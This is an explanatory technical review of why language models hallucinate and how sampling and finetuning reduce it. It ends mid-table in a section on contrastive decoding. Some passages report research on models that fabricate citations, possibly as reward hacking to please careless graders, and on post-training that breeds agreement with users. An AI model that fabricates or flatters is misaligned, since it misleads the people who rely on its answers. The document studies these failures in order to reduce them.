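# Reducing hallucinations in large language models through sampling and finetuning

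## What counts as a hallucination and why models produce them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. A hallucination is a plausible statement by such a model that is false or that the text supplied to it does not support. Familiar examples include wrong dates of birth, invented court rulings and references to nonexistent articles. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention lawyers who faced a $5,000 fine after submitting legal research that cited invented cases.

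To deal with hallucinations, developers can connect the model to a search engine or build a detector that flags doubtful answers after the model writes them. They can also try to lower the rate of false statements itself by changing how they sample text from the model or by finetuning it, which means training it further on chosen material. Success is harder to judge than it seems, because a model can produce fewer false statements either by getting more answers right or by saying less.

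### Errors about the world and errors about a text

A statement is factual if it agrees with the real world, and faithful if it agrees with a text in the prompt, the input a user gives the model. Suppose a user pastes in a company report that shows a loss and asks for a summary. A summary that says the company made a profit is unfaithful. So is one that adds the founder's name when the report never gives it, even if the name is correct. A summary that copies a mistake from the report is faithful but false. When the user asks a question without providing a text, only factuality applies.

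Other papers use different names for roughly this split. Kalai and Vempala call errors against a supplied source "closed-domain" and the rest "open-domain". They see no clear statistical reason why closed-domain errors must occur, because anyone who can check outputs against the source can filter out the bad ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use "intrinsic" for contradictions of the user's prompt and "extrinsic" for contradictions of the training data or outside reality. Their example of an intrinsic error involves no source document. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3.

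Researchers also disagree about whether a hallucination has to sound confident. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of lecture notes from an MIT course, counts any false information that a model outputs. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for reserving the word for confident errors, because an answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1947" lets the reader know it may be wrong. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so. The same set of answers can yield quite different hallucination rates, depending on whether researchers count hedged errors.

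Kim and colleagues classify errors by whether the model can be brought to answer correctly, which affects which remedies can work. They ask the model each failed question again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, meaning that the model has the information but applies it inconsistently. If none does, they call it a confabulation. When they re-ran 14 published methods on two models, the methods for reducing errors worked far better on semantic illusions. This is to be expected, because a change in sampling cannot supply a fact the model did not learn in training. However, the test requires only one correct answer among all the variants, so on a question with few plausible answers, a lucky guess can be mistaken for stored knowledge.

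### How a model writes, and how developers train it

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. A separate procedure, called decoding, then picks a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

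When a model continues "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it puts nearly all its probability on dates, because nearly every text of this form continues with one. One date stands out if the training text contained that birthday many times, but if the birthday never appeared, that probability is spread thinly over the calendar. Whichever date decoding then picks, the result is fluent, specific and probably wrong. Kalai and Vempala point out that any probability distribution over whole documents can also be written as a series of next-token probabilities, so generating text one token at a time is not by itself a statistical cause of hallucination.

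The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, developers show the model a vast body of text and adjust it to give high probability to whatever token actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues documents but has no particular habit of answering questions. Everything afterwards goes by the name of post-training:

- Supervised finetuning continues the training on example prompts with good answers, written by people or by another model. The model learns to imitate them, including their length and their tone of certainty.
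- Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better one relatively more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular version that works from the pairs alone, without a separate model to score answers.
- In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scorer may be a program or a second model trained on human judgements. Developers usually add a KL anchor, a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

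None of these stages checks facts unless someone adds a check. Supervised finetuning rewards outputs that resemble the examples, and the other two reward whatever the judge or scorer favours. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* notes that one side effect of training on human feedback is a systematic tendency to agree with the user.

### Why a base model makes false statements

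The most discussed account of why models hallucinate comes from Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They set out to prove that a base model will state falsehoods even if its training text contains none. The claim needs proof because a model could avoid errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by reciting random training documents. Both models would do very badly at the pretraining task, which is to match the distribution of human text, and the proof relies on that task.

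It works by comparing writing with an easier job, that of telling valid texts from invalid ones. Take all the plausible texts of some kind and divide them into a valid set V and a set of errors E. Build a quiz in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can take this quiz: count its answer as "valid" when it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as "invalid" otherwise. The theorem then states:

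error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two comes from comparing the model's error rates in writing and on the quiz. Suppose the model gives a false text a probability above 1/|E|. That text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz items, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate on the quiz. Now suppose the model wrongly gives some valid texts a probability below the 1/|E| threshold. If the model is calibrated, meaning here that its own output falls below the threshold about as often as real text does, then low-probability texts must still make up about that share of its output. There are too few valid texts to fill that share, so most of it consists of errors.

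The two subtracted terms are usually small. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a percentage point. The other term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the model's output and real text at that threshold. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the gap were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its training score. When a fact follows from no pattern, quiz performance is close to chance, so the error rate is close to one half and the bound on false statements approaches 100%.

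Kalai and colleagues estimate how often such facts come up using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of a birdwatcher's 1,000 logged sightings are of species that appear only once in the log, about one in five of the next sightings should be of a species new to the log. In the same way, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be absent from that text, and a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the training text.

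The "at least 20%" figure is an approximation for very large training sets. The exact theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million birthday statements, this term is about 12 percentage points, which would remove most of the 20%; with a hundred million, it is about 1.5. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version of the result without prompts or the option of declining to answer, and the newer paper adds both. Both papers also show that the lower bound could not be raised by much, because a calibrated or nearly calibrated model can keep its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

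Facts seen once are only one source of error. Models miscount letters because they receive DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spells the word out and counts correctly. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text and fail on problems that no computer can solve in reasonable time. The singleton bound does not explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most publications should appear in the training text many times, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that hallucinating them is not statistically necessary. The two papers reasonably attribute these hallucinations to limited capacity or a poor fit.

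### Assumptions and replies

The proof assumes that the training text is error-free and that test questions follow the same distribution as the training data. The singleton result also assumes that each correct answer is random, is unrelated to the others and can be expressed in only one way. According to the paper, relaxing these assumptions would probably lead to more errors in most cases. The proof also classifies every response as wholly valid or wholly wrong, so a biography with one wrong date among fifty correct claims counts as an error.

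The theorem depends most on its calibration assumption, which applies only to base models. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well after it. Once finetuning moves a model away from the training distribution, δ can be large, and the theorem then gives no lower bound on the hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached never hallucinates if it says "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk for the organisation FAR.AI, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce the rate to zero. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is therefore easy to misread, because "calibrated" there describes how the model distributes probability over texts. A model can give accurate confidence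 percentages in its answers, or decline when unsure, without being calibrated in that sense.

Xu and colleagues argued for inevitability on different grounds, using computability theory to conclude that any language model must err on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki and colleagues replied that enough good data and suitable algorithms can bring the probability of error arbitrarily close to zero. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) agrees with Suzuki on this point and objects that Xu's proof needs an infinite set of inputs and counts every kind of error as a hallucination, but it also concludes, for a different reason, that hallucination is inevitable. Suzuki's reply is the relevant one for anyone trying to lower the hallucination rate, because a model can fail on infinitely many inputs that almost never come up.

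*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) does address the practical argument, and holds that calibration alone cannot fix errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" helps when the model's uncertainty tracks its mistakes, but does little for falsehoods the model is fully confident in. How many hallucinations are of this second kind is an empirical question that the theorem cannot answer. Another family of theories, surveyed in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), treats the model as a lossy compressor that discards some of the information in its training data. This would fit the invented references better than the singleton bound does.

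The quantities in the theory are also hard to measure. *Innovation* (2026), which looks for the weakest condition that implies hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's framework, notes that researchers can estimate the unseen facts and the miscalibration only indirectly. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the predicted link between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

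### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training because of how benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compare models, are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that doesn't know somebody's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point if it guesses a date and no chance if it declines to answer. Under this scoring, declining is never the best strategy, whatever the model's beliefs. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and WildBench gave some. Benchmark scores influence models because developers use them to choose data, methods and final versions.

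The 2026 paper shows how measuring only accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, can make a remedy for hallucination look harmful. Four models answered each of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed and abstained if they did not. Accuracy fell for all four models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 71% to 61%, but its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when one point was deducted for each wrong answer. Those figures imply that its wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to about 9%.

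Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state the penalty for errors. The penalty determines how confident a model should be before it answers. With such instructions, the remedy beat the baseline at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the instructions did not allow abstaining, so the authors replaced the agreement check with a step that picks the better of two answers.

None of this shows that the incentive *caused* the hallucinations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate the effects of incentive and ignorance. He preregistered his hypotheses and analysis, then asked open models at successive stages of training 900 questions on law, science and medicine. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but reduced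 it in the three original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. A fourth base model, added later, fabricated more when asked. A scorer trained only on the surface features of citations, without information about whether the cited works exist, rated the post-trained output higher 86% of the time.

These results look like those of a model that has learned to please a careless grader, although the registered prediction that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting failed. The other results could arise because the model was simply following the request for sources, and base models may fabricate less partly because they cite less. Naboulsi's own answer is "possibly, but not proven", and his labels come from a single annotator. A firm answer would need an experiment that changes the reward during training.

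### One hundred questions

To illustrate the measurement problem, suppose two models take the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Model B gets 38 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 42.

A press release could accurately describe this result using any of four measures. Errors fall from 60% to 20% of all questions, and from 60% to 34% of attempted questions, because B made 20 mistakes in 58 attempts. Accuracy falls from 40% to 38%. Coverage, the share of questions a model attempts, falls from 100% to 58%.

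The model has probably learned nothing about the world. If B is just A with a habit of abstaining, then of the 42 questions B declined, A got 40 wrong and two right. That is a good trade for most purposes, because the two models tie if each error loses a twentieth of a point, and B wins under any heavier penalty. But it is different from answering more questions correctly. B could also have gained some right answers and lost others, which would show up only in a question-by-question comparison, not in the totals.

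Real models show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answers slightly more questions correctly but makes almost three times as many errors.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 40% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
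| Model B (invented) | 38% | 20% | 42% | 34% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

Abstention is one of four ways a measured hallucination rate can fall. The best is for the model to give more correct answers. A model that turned ten of A's errors into right answers would get 50 right and 50 wrong, which is a smaller drop in errors than B's, but it would give people more correct information. In long answers, a model can also make fewer claims and leave out the details it tends to get wrong. Finally, it can hedge, either by adding "I think" or by giving a vaguer answer. "Sometime in autumn" is true far more often than "September 30", but it is less useful.

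An intervention that makes a model say less can, in the extreme, make it say nothing. *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers disabled part of Liquid, a model that handles images and text. On a yes-or-no test for imagined objects, the share of "yes" answers fell from 78% to 0% and the score improved, but in open-ended use every output was empty. To detect such cases, the paper proposes checking that the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" still varies from input to input, and that its average still differs between questions whose true answer is yes and those whose true answer is no.

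### TruthfulQA and FActScore

Research on reducing hallucination often uses two measures, and each misses some of these routes. One is TruthfulQA, published by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans in 2022, which has 817 questions that invite a common misconception or superstition, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles. The best model in the original tests answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to do worse, presumably because they had learned more of people's false beliefs.

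TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it contains no false claim, so "I have no comment" passes. It therefore also scores how informative the answers are, and a truthfulness score means little without the informativeness score. Many researchers use the multiple-choice version, in which the model ranks fixed answers and cannot abstain. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in 2025 that simple rules about the wording of the options can identify most of that version's correct answers without the question. The questions have also been public for years and may well be in the training data of newer models. Since misconceptions are only a small part of the errors models make, a high score is little evidence that a model will be accurate on obscure facts such as birthdays.

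Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to evaluate long answers. The model writes a biography, and a second model splits it into atomic claims, which are single statements that can be checked separately, such as "she was born in Leeds". A checker then looks for support for each claim in Wikipedia. The share of supported claims is the answer's factual precision, and the final score is the average precision over all the people for whom the model wrote a biography rather than declining.

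FActScore thus leaves refusals out of the average and does not penalize omissions. A biography with 30 claims, 21 of them supported, has a precision of 70%. A shorter version with ten claims, nine of them supported, scores 90%. It has one unsupported claim instead of nine, but it gives the reader only nine supported facts instead of 21. Comparisons by FActScore should therefore also report the number of claims and the refusal rate. The measure also gives every claim equal weight, so "she was a person" counts as much as the date of her death, and a model can raise its score by adding obvious facts. Because claims are checked against Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia omits counts against the model as much as an invented one.

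## Reducing the randomness of sampling

The easiest way to lower a hallucination rate is to change how the decoding software picks each token, without changing the model. Sampling sometimes picks an improbable token, and when a fact depends on that token, the result is usually wrong. This is why setting the temperature to zero is common advice for factual work. How much it helps depends on what share of the model's errors come from sampling rather than from its most probable answer being wrong.

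### Temperature and nucleus sampling

If the model gives token i the logit z_i, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the software samples from the probabilities that the model learned in training. A lower T stretches the gaps between logits and moves probability towards the top token, while a higher T evens the probabilities out. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software treats that setting as greedy decoding.

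Nucleus sampling, or top-p, cuts off the improbable tail instead. The software sorts the tokens from most to least probable and keeps the first J of them, where J is the smallest number for which

p_1 + p_2 + … + p_J ≥ p

Nucleus sampling then sets the probability of every token outside the nucleus to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and samples from them. With p = 0.9, the nucleus may contain a single token when one continuation is much more likely than the rest, and hundreds at the start of a sentence, where many continuations are plausible.

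"Barack Obama was born in 1961" is true, and changing one token to "1962" makes it false. Imagine a model that gives 1961 a probability of 70%, 1962 15%, 1960 10% and 1963 5%. The chance of a false sentence then depends entirely on the decoding:

| Setting | Chance of 1961 | Chance of a wrong year |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at T = 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 74% | 26% |
| Sampling at T = 0.5 | 93% | 7% |
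| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

These risks build up in a long answer. If an answer contains twenty such tokens and each has a 95% chance of being correct, all twenty are correct only 36% of the time.

If we swap the first two probabilities, so that the model favours 1962, reducing randomness makes the model less accurate. It produces the right year 15% of the time at T = 1, about 4% of the time at T = 0.5, and never with greedy decoding.

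### How much error the draw adds

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of less random sampling on five base models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In its test, FactualityPrompts, the model writes a continuation of each of 16,000 sentences, half of them true and half false.

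The paper used two main scores. Named-entity error is the share of names, places, dates and similar items in the continuation that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The entailment ratio is the share of continuations that a separate model judges to follow from the closest Wikipedia sentences. Both scores are rough because, as with FActScore, true details that Wikipedia omits count as errors, and a name from the article passes even when the sentence around it is false. On 200 continuations, both scores agreed well with the labels of one expert, who also co-wrote the paper (absolute correlations of about 0.8). The correlations fell below 0.5 when the labels combined the expert's votes with those of two crowd workers.

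For true prompts, the results were:

| Model size | Entity error, nucleus p = 0.9 | Entity error, greedy | Repetition, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% | 59.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% | 33.1% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% | 19.4% |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% | 15.9% |

Removing the randomness cut the error by about 12.5 points in each of the three larger models, but even the largest still left about one entity in five unsupported. Lee and colleagues read through the remaining errors, which occurred without any random draw, and found two main types. In one, the model mixed up similar entities. For example, it attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar books, instead of Nicholas Sparks. In the other, the model made something up, such as the claim that the actor Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister.

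The last column shows that greedy decoding makes the text more repetitive. Given a sentence about lung cancer, the 530-billion-parameter model wrote that more than 228,000 Americans would be diagnosed with the disease that year, then repeated that sentence until it ran out of space. A model stuck in a loop makes no new claims that could be wrong, so part of greedy decoding's advantage may come from making fewer claims. The entailment ratio does not rule this out, because a continuation that repeats one supported sentence presumably scores well there too.

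### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee and colleagues wanted the accuracy of greedy decoding without the loops. They guessed that randomness does little harm at the start of a sentence and more harm towards the end. "Samuel Witwer's father is" commits the writer to nothing, and the falsehood arrives with the words after it. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks the nucleus as the sentence goes on. For the t-th token of a sentence it uses

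p_t = max(ω, p · λ^(t−1))

where p is the starting value, λ is the factor by which the nucleus shrinks at each step, and ω is a floor. After each full stop, t goes back to 1.

With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the nucleus probability is 0.90 for the first token of a sentence, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth. It reaches the floor of 0.30 at the twelfth token and stays there until the sentence ends.

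The authors added the parts one at a time on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which shows what each contributes. They measured variety as the share of distinct four-word sequences across ten continuations of the same prompt.

| Decoding (true prompts) | Entity error | Entailed | Repetition | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| Shrinking nucleus only | 41.1% | 10.8% | 30.7% | 0.43 |
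| With reset at each sentence | 41.5% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 0.52 |
| With reset and floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |
| With reset and floor of 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.78 |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |

Shrinking the nucleus accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy, and the reset removes most of the loops. The full method recovers a good deal of variety at close to greedy decoding's accuracy, but does not beat it at this setting. A faster decay (λ = 0.5, ω = 0.2) reached an error rate of 39.3%, just below that of greedy decoding, with repetition at 16.1%. The trade-off remains, because a higher floor increases both variety and errors. Real Wikipedia articles scored 0.77 for variety.

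Comparing factual-nucleus sampling with a lower constant p is fairer than comparing it with p = 0.9. In the paper's plots, it made fewer entity errors than constant values from 0.3 to 0.7 at the same level of variety. Setting p by a token's position in the sentence is still crude, though. "In 1961, Barack Obama was born" puts the risky token near the front, where p is still high, and a full stop inside an abbreviation would presumably reset p in mid-sentence.

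### The training half of the same paper

The paper's main result is that entity error fell from 33.3% to 14.5% for the 530-billion-parameter model. Most of that drop came from further training and little from the sampler.

Developers usually split long documents into chunks for training. A sentence such as "He previously served as a U.S. senator from Illinois" may then reach the model without the context that identifies "he", and the model can attach the fact to the wrong person. Lee and colleagues put the title of the Wikipedia article before every sentence, a step they call TopicPrefix, and trained the model further on the result. They also tried changing the training objective to ignore prediction errors in the first half of each sentence, so that the model learns mainly from the second half, where facts tend to be.

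More training on plain Wikipedia text did not reduce the 1.3-billion-parameter model's entity error, which went from 52.4% to 52.5% with ordinary nucleus sampling. Adding the titles lowered it to 34.4% with the same sampler and to 27.6% with factual-nucleus sampling. However, with factual-nucleus sampling, the share of entailed continuations fell from 10.1% to 8.7%. The titles may have taught the model to mention names that belong to the topic without making more true statements about them. Adding the half-sentence objective raised entailment to 17.4%, but repetition doubled to about 14%.

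For the largest model, training with the titles and the objective together lowered entity error from 33.3% to 18.3% under ordinary nucleus sampling. Switching the sampler lowered it by another 3.8 points but also reduced variety from 0.68 to 0.33. The test checks output against Wikipedia, which also supplied the training text, so it may overstate how well the method works on topics that Wikipedia covers well.

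### Setting the nucleus by what an ideal model would not know

A sampler that relies only on position or only on probabilities cannot distinguish a gap in knowledge from an open choice. A model spreads its probability over many names when it has not learned who wrote a film, and over many harmless openings when it starts a new sentence. The two distributions can look alike, but caution is needed only in the first case.

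*REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to tell whether a model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because the text could continue in many ways. The method uses entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and higher the more evenly the probability is shared. Within a family of models trained on the same text, entropy tends to fall as the models get bigger. If it falls steeply at some point in a text, a bigger model could predict what comes next. If it barely changes, many next words are plausible whatever the model's size.

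The method works in four steps:

1. The developers run seven models of the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, over Wikipedia and web text and record each model's entropy at every token.
2. They train a copy of the smallest model to predict, from the preceding text, the curve along which entropy falls with size.
3. During writing, this small model reads the last 40 tokens and supplies two numbers: the entropy expected of the large model, and the value at which the curve would level off for an infinitely large one. The difference between them is the residual entropy, the part of the uncertainty that comes from the model's own ignorance.
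4. The sampler sets the nucleus to exp(−residual entropy / T), where T is a tuning constant separate from the sampling temperature.

A residual of zero gives a nucleus of 1, so any token can be sampled. When T = 2, a residual of 1 gives a nucleus of 0.61, and a residual of 2 gives 0.37.

Chang and colleagues prove that with T = 1 and a perfect estimate of the residual, the sampler excludes every false token. The proof assumes that the model's most probable tokens are true and that their relative probabilities are right, so it doesn't cover errors like the Gayle Forman one. It also assumes that an infinitely large model is ideal, and they concede that limited training data could make this false. A model with 70 million parameters can't memorize how many writers each film had, but it can learn that uncertainty should be low where a specific name should come next. Chang and colleagues found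 that this rough signal was accurate enough to help.

In the paper's plots for FactualityPrompts, REAL sampling is more factual than ordinary nucleus sampling and the other cut-off rules at every level of variety. The paper also retested factual-nucleus sampling, whose advantage over ordinary nucleus sampling appeared when variety was low. It claims greater factuality than greedy decoding only for REAL sampling combined with contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's predictions from a stronger one's.

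Human ratings favored REAL sampling less strongly than the automatic scores did. Two paid workers rated continuations of each of 100 true prompts, comparing REAL sampling at T = 2 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.6. They rated REAL sampling more factual in 26% of comparisons and less factual in 20.5%, with the rest tied, but this difference was not statistically significant. Its lead in overall quality (29.5% to 17%) was significant, as was the factuality lead when it was combined with contrastive decoding (35.5% to 21.5%). The workers' factuality ratings correlated only weakly, at 0.37. REAL sampling slowed text generation by about 11%. All of these tests used base models of around seven billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how the method would affect a modern chat model.

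### Is zero the best temperature?

The largest recent test of temperature, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), measured how faithful models are to documents in the prompt. Roig ran 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs at each setting, using about 172 billion tokens in total. He used templates to generate the documents from a database of invented facts, so that a program could score every answer without a human or a model as judge. Some questions were about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication.

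Temperature had little effect on overall accuracy. With 32,000-token prompts, the shortest tested, a model's accuracy typically differed by about two points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models differed by 72 points. For a few models, the gap between temperatures was seven to nine points.

A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware. It gave the lowest fabrication rate in only 47%. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for the majority of models, but his count supports only the narrower claim that zero is not always best for fabrication. The count compares zero with the best of three higher temperatures. If temperature had no effect, zero would have the lowest rate about a quarter of the time, so 47% is slight evidence in its favour. Small differences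 are also hard to interpret, because one model's fabrication rate at temperature zero was 24.0% on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type.

His evidence on loops is much stronger. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B ran on endlessly in 14% of its answers at temperature zero and 2% at temperature 1. With prompts of 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7, a far more capable model, did so in 2.6% of its answers at temperature zero and 0.05% at temperature 1. The problem hardly arose with shorter prompts. Greedy decoding cannot escape a repeating pattern once repetition is the most probable continuation, as Lee and colleagues had seen in base models.

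Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a company that sells AI software to businesses. He discloses that generative AI drafted most of the paper's text before human revision. He tested no temperatures between 0 and 0.4. The models date from 2025 or earlier, none is a closed commercial system, and all the material is in English. Nobody has replicated the results with another method.

### Errors that survive resampling

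Removing the randomness from sampling can still leave many factual errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 short trivia questions. Each pair consisted of a base model and its post-trained version, and all the models answered by greedy decoding, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero. The post-trained models got between 52% and 62% of the questions wrong according to the paper's main table, though an appendix breakdown for four of the five implies lower rates of roughly 43% to 52%.

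The authors then selected the confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. They sampled ten new answers to each of 1,000 questions that had led to such errors, using two post-trained models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B.

| Temperature | Same false answer, Mistral | Same false answer, Qwen | Right answer, Mistral | Right answer, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
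| 0.2 | 94% | 96% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 87% | 4% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 68% | 72% | 7% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 50% | 12% | 11% |

At a temperature of 0.7, the same false entity reappeared in about seven out of ten resamples. More randomness reduced this repetition but seldom produced the correct answer. The repetition also undermines methods that sample several answers and take a vote, since the false answer tends to win.

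However, the authors resampled only the confident errors, which made up about 5% to 16% of the post-trained models' mistakes in the main table. These answers were also likely to recur because they were selected for their high probabilities. At temperature 1, a four-token answer at the 95% threshold should recur at least 81% of the time, so the reported 44% and 50% are oddly low unless the answers were much longer.

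Other figures in the preprint are also inconsistent. The text gives 68.4% both as the share of errors that are stable and as the share of resamples that repeat the error. In the main table, post-trained Mistral answers fewer questions correctly than its base model, but in the appendix it answers more. I would not rely on any single percentage. The broad pattern is more reliable, because two annotators checked 500 confident errors and confirmed 98.6% as real, and post-training increased such errors at least tenfold in both sets of counts.

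Huang and colleagues followed one Llama model through the stages of its post-training to see where the confidence comes from. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised finetuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning. Confident correct answers also rose, from 6% to 25% of all questions, so post-training had sharpened the model's probabilities whether its answer was right or wrong. Huang and colleagues propose a version of DPO that caps how far training can push the preferred answer ahead of the rejected one. After eight passes over the data, Mistral made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it. After one pass, the cap had prevented only 39 confident errors.

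### Which errors come from randomness

An error comes from randomness if the true token was the most probable one but the sampler drew another. Lower temperatures and smaller nuclei remove such errors, so the model gets more answers right without declining any. In Lee and colleagues' test, switching from a nucleus of 0.9 to greedy decoding removed about 24% of entity errors in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 37% in the 530-billion-parameter model. The reservation about loops applies to these results. The share grew with model size, presumably because a larger model more often gives the true token the highest probability.

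In the 2026 document test, the effect shrank to a couple of points. This may be largely because reading an answer off a page is a different task from continuing a sentence about lung cancer. Post-training probably also explains some of the difference. In the Llama model that Huang and colleagues followed, entropy at the first token of the answer fell from 3.6 in the base model to 1.9 in the final version, which leaves less probability on alternative tokens that could be drawn by chance.

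Sampling settings cannot correct an error when the wrong answer is the one the model considers most likely, such as the wrong novelist or a confident false answer to a trivia question. They also don't help with a birthday that was absent from the training text. Greedy decoding makes the model give the same wrong date every time instead of different ones.

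## Contrasting predictions during decoding

Contrastive methods target the errors that less random sampling leaves in place, by changing which token comes out on top. They compute two predictions for the next token, one better informed than the other, and score each token x by how far the first exceeds the second:

score(x) = log p_better(x) − log p_worse(x)

Contrastive decoding compares the probabilities that a better-informed and a worse-informed prediction assign to each token, and scores the token by the logarithm of their ratio. A token that both predictions favour equally gains nothing, so the score should favour what the worse-informed prediction lacked. The original version, from 2022, subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's and was meant to make text more fluent and coherent. Later versions target hallucination and differ mainly in what they subtract.

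### Subtracting an earlier layer

A language model revises its internal representation of the text layer by layer, and normally only the last layer's output is converted to logits. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) applied the same conversion to earlier layers to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, predictions of words like "was" and "the" settled by the middle layers, while predictions of names and dates kept changing until the last few. The researchers concluded that the later layers add factual knowledge, and that subtracting an earlier layer's predictions from the last layer's should emphasize it.

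For each new token, DoLa works in three steps:

1. It computes a prediction from every second layer in a chosen range, for example the upper half of the model.
2. It picks the layer M whose prediction differs most from that of the final layer N. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions.
3. It gives each token the score log(q_N(x) / q_M(x)), where q is a layer's probability for the token, and turns the scores into probabilities in the same way as logits.

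Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Washington State. With invented numbers:

| Token | Final layer | Early layer | Ratio | Probability after the contrast |
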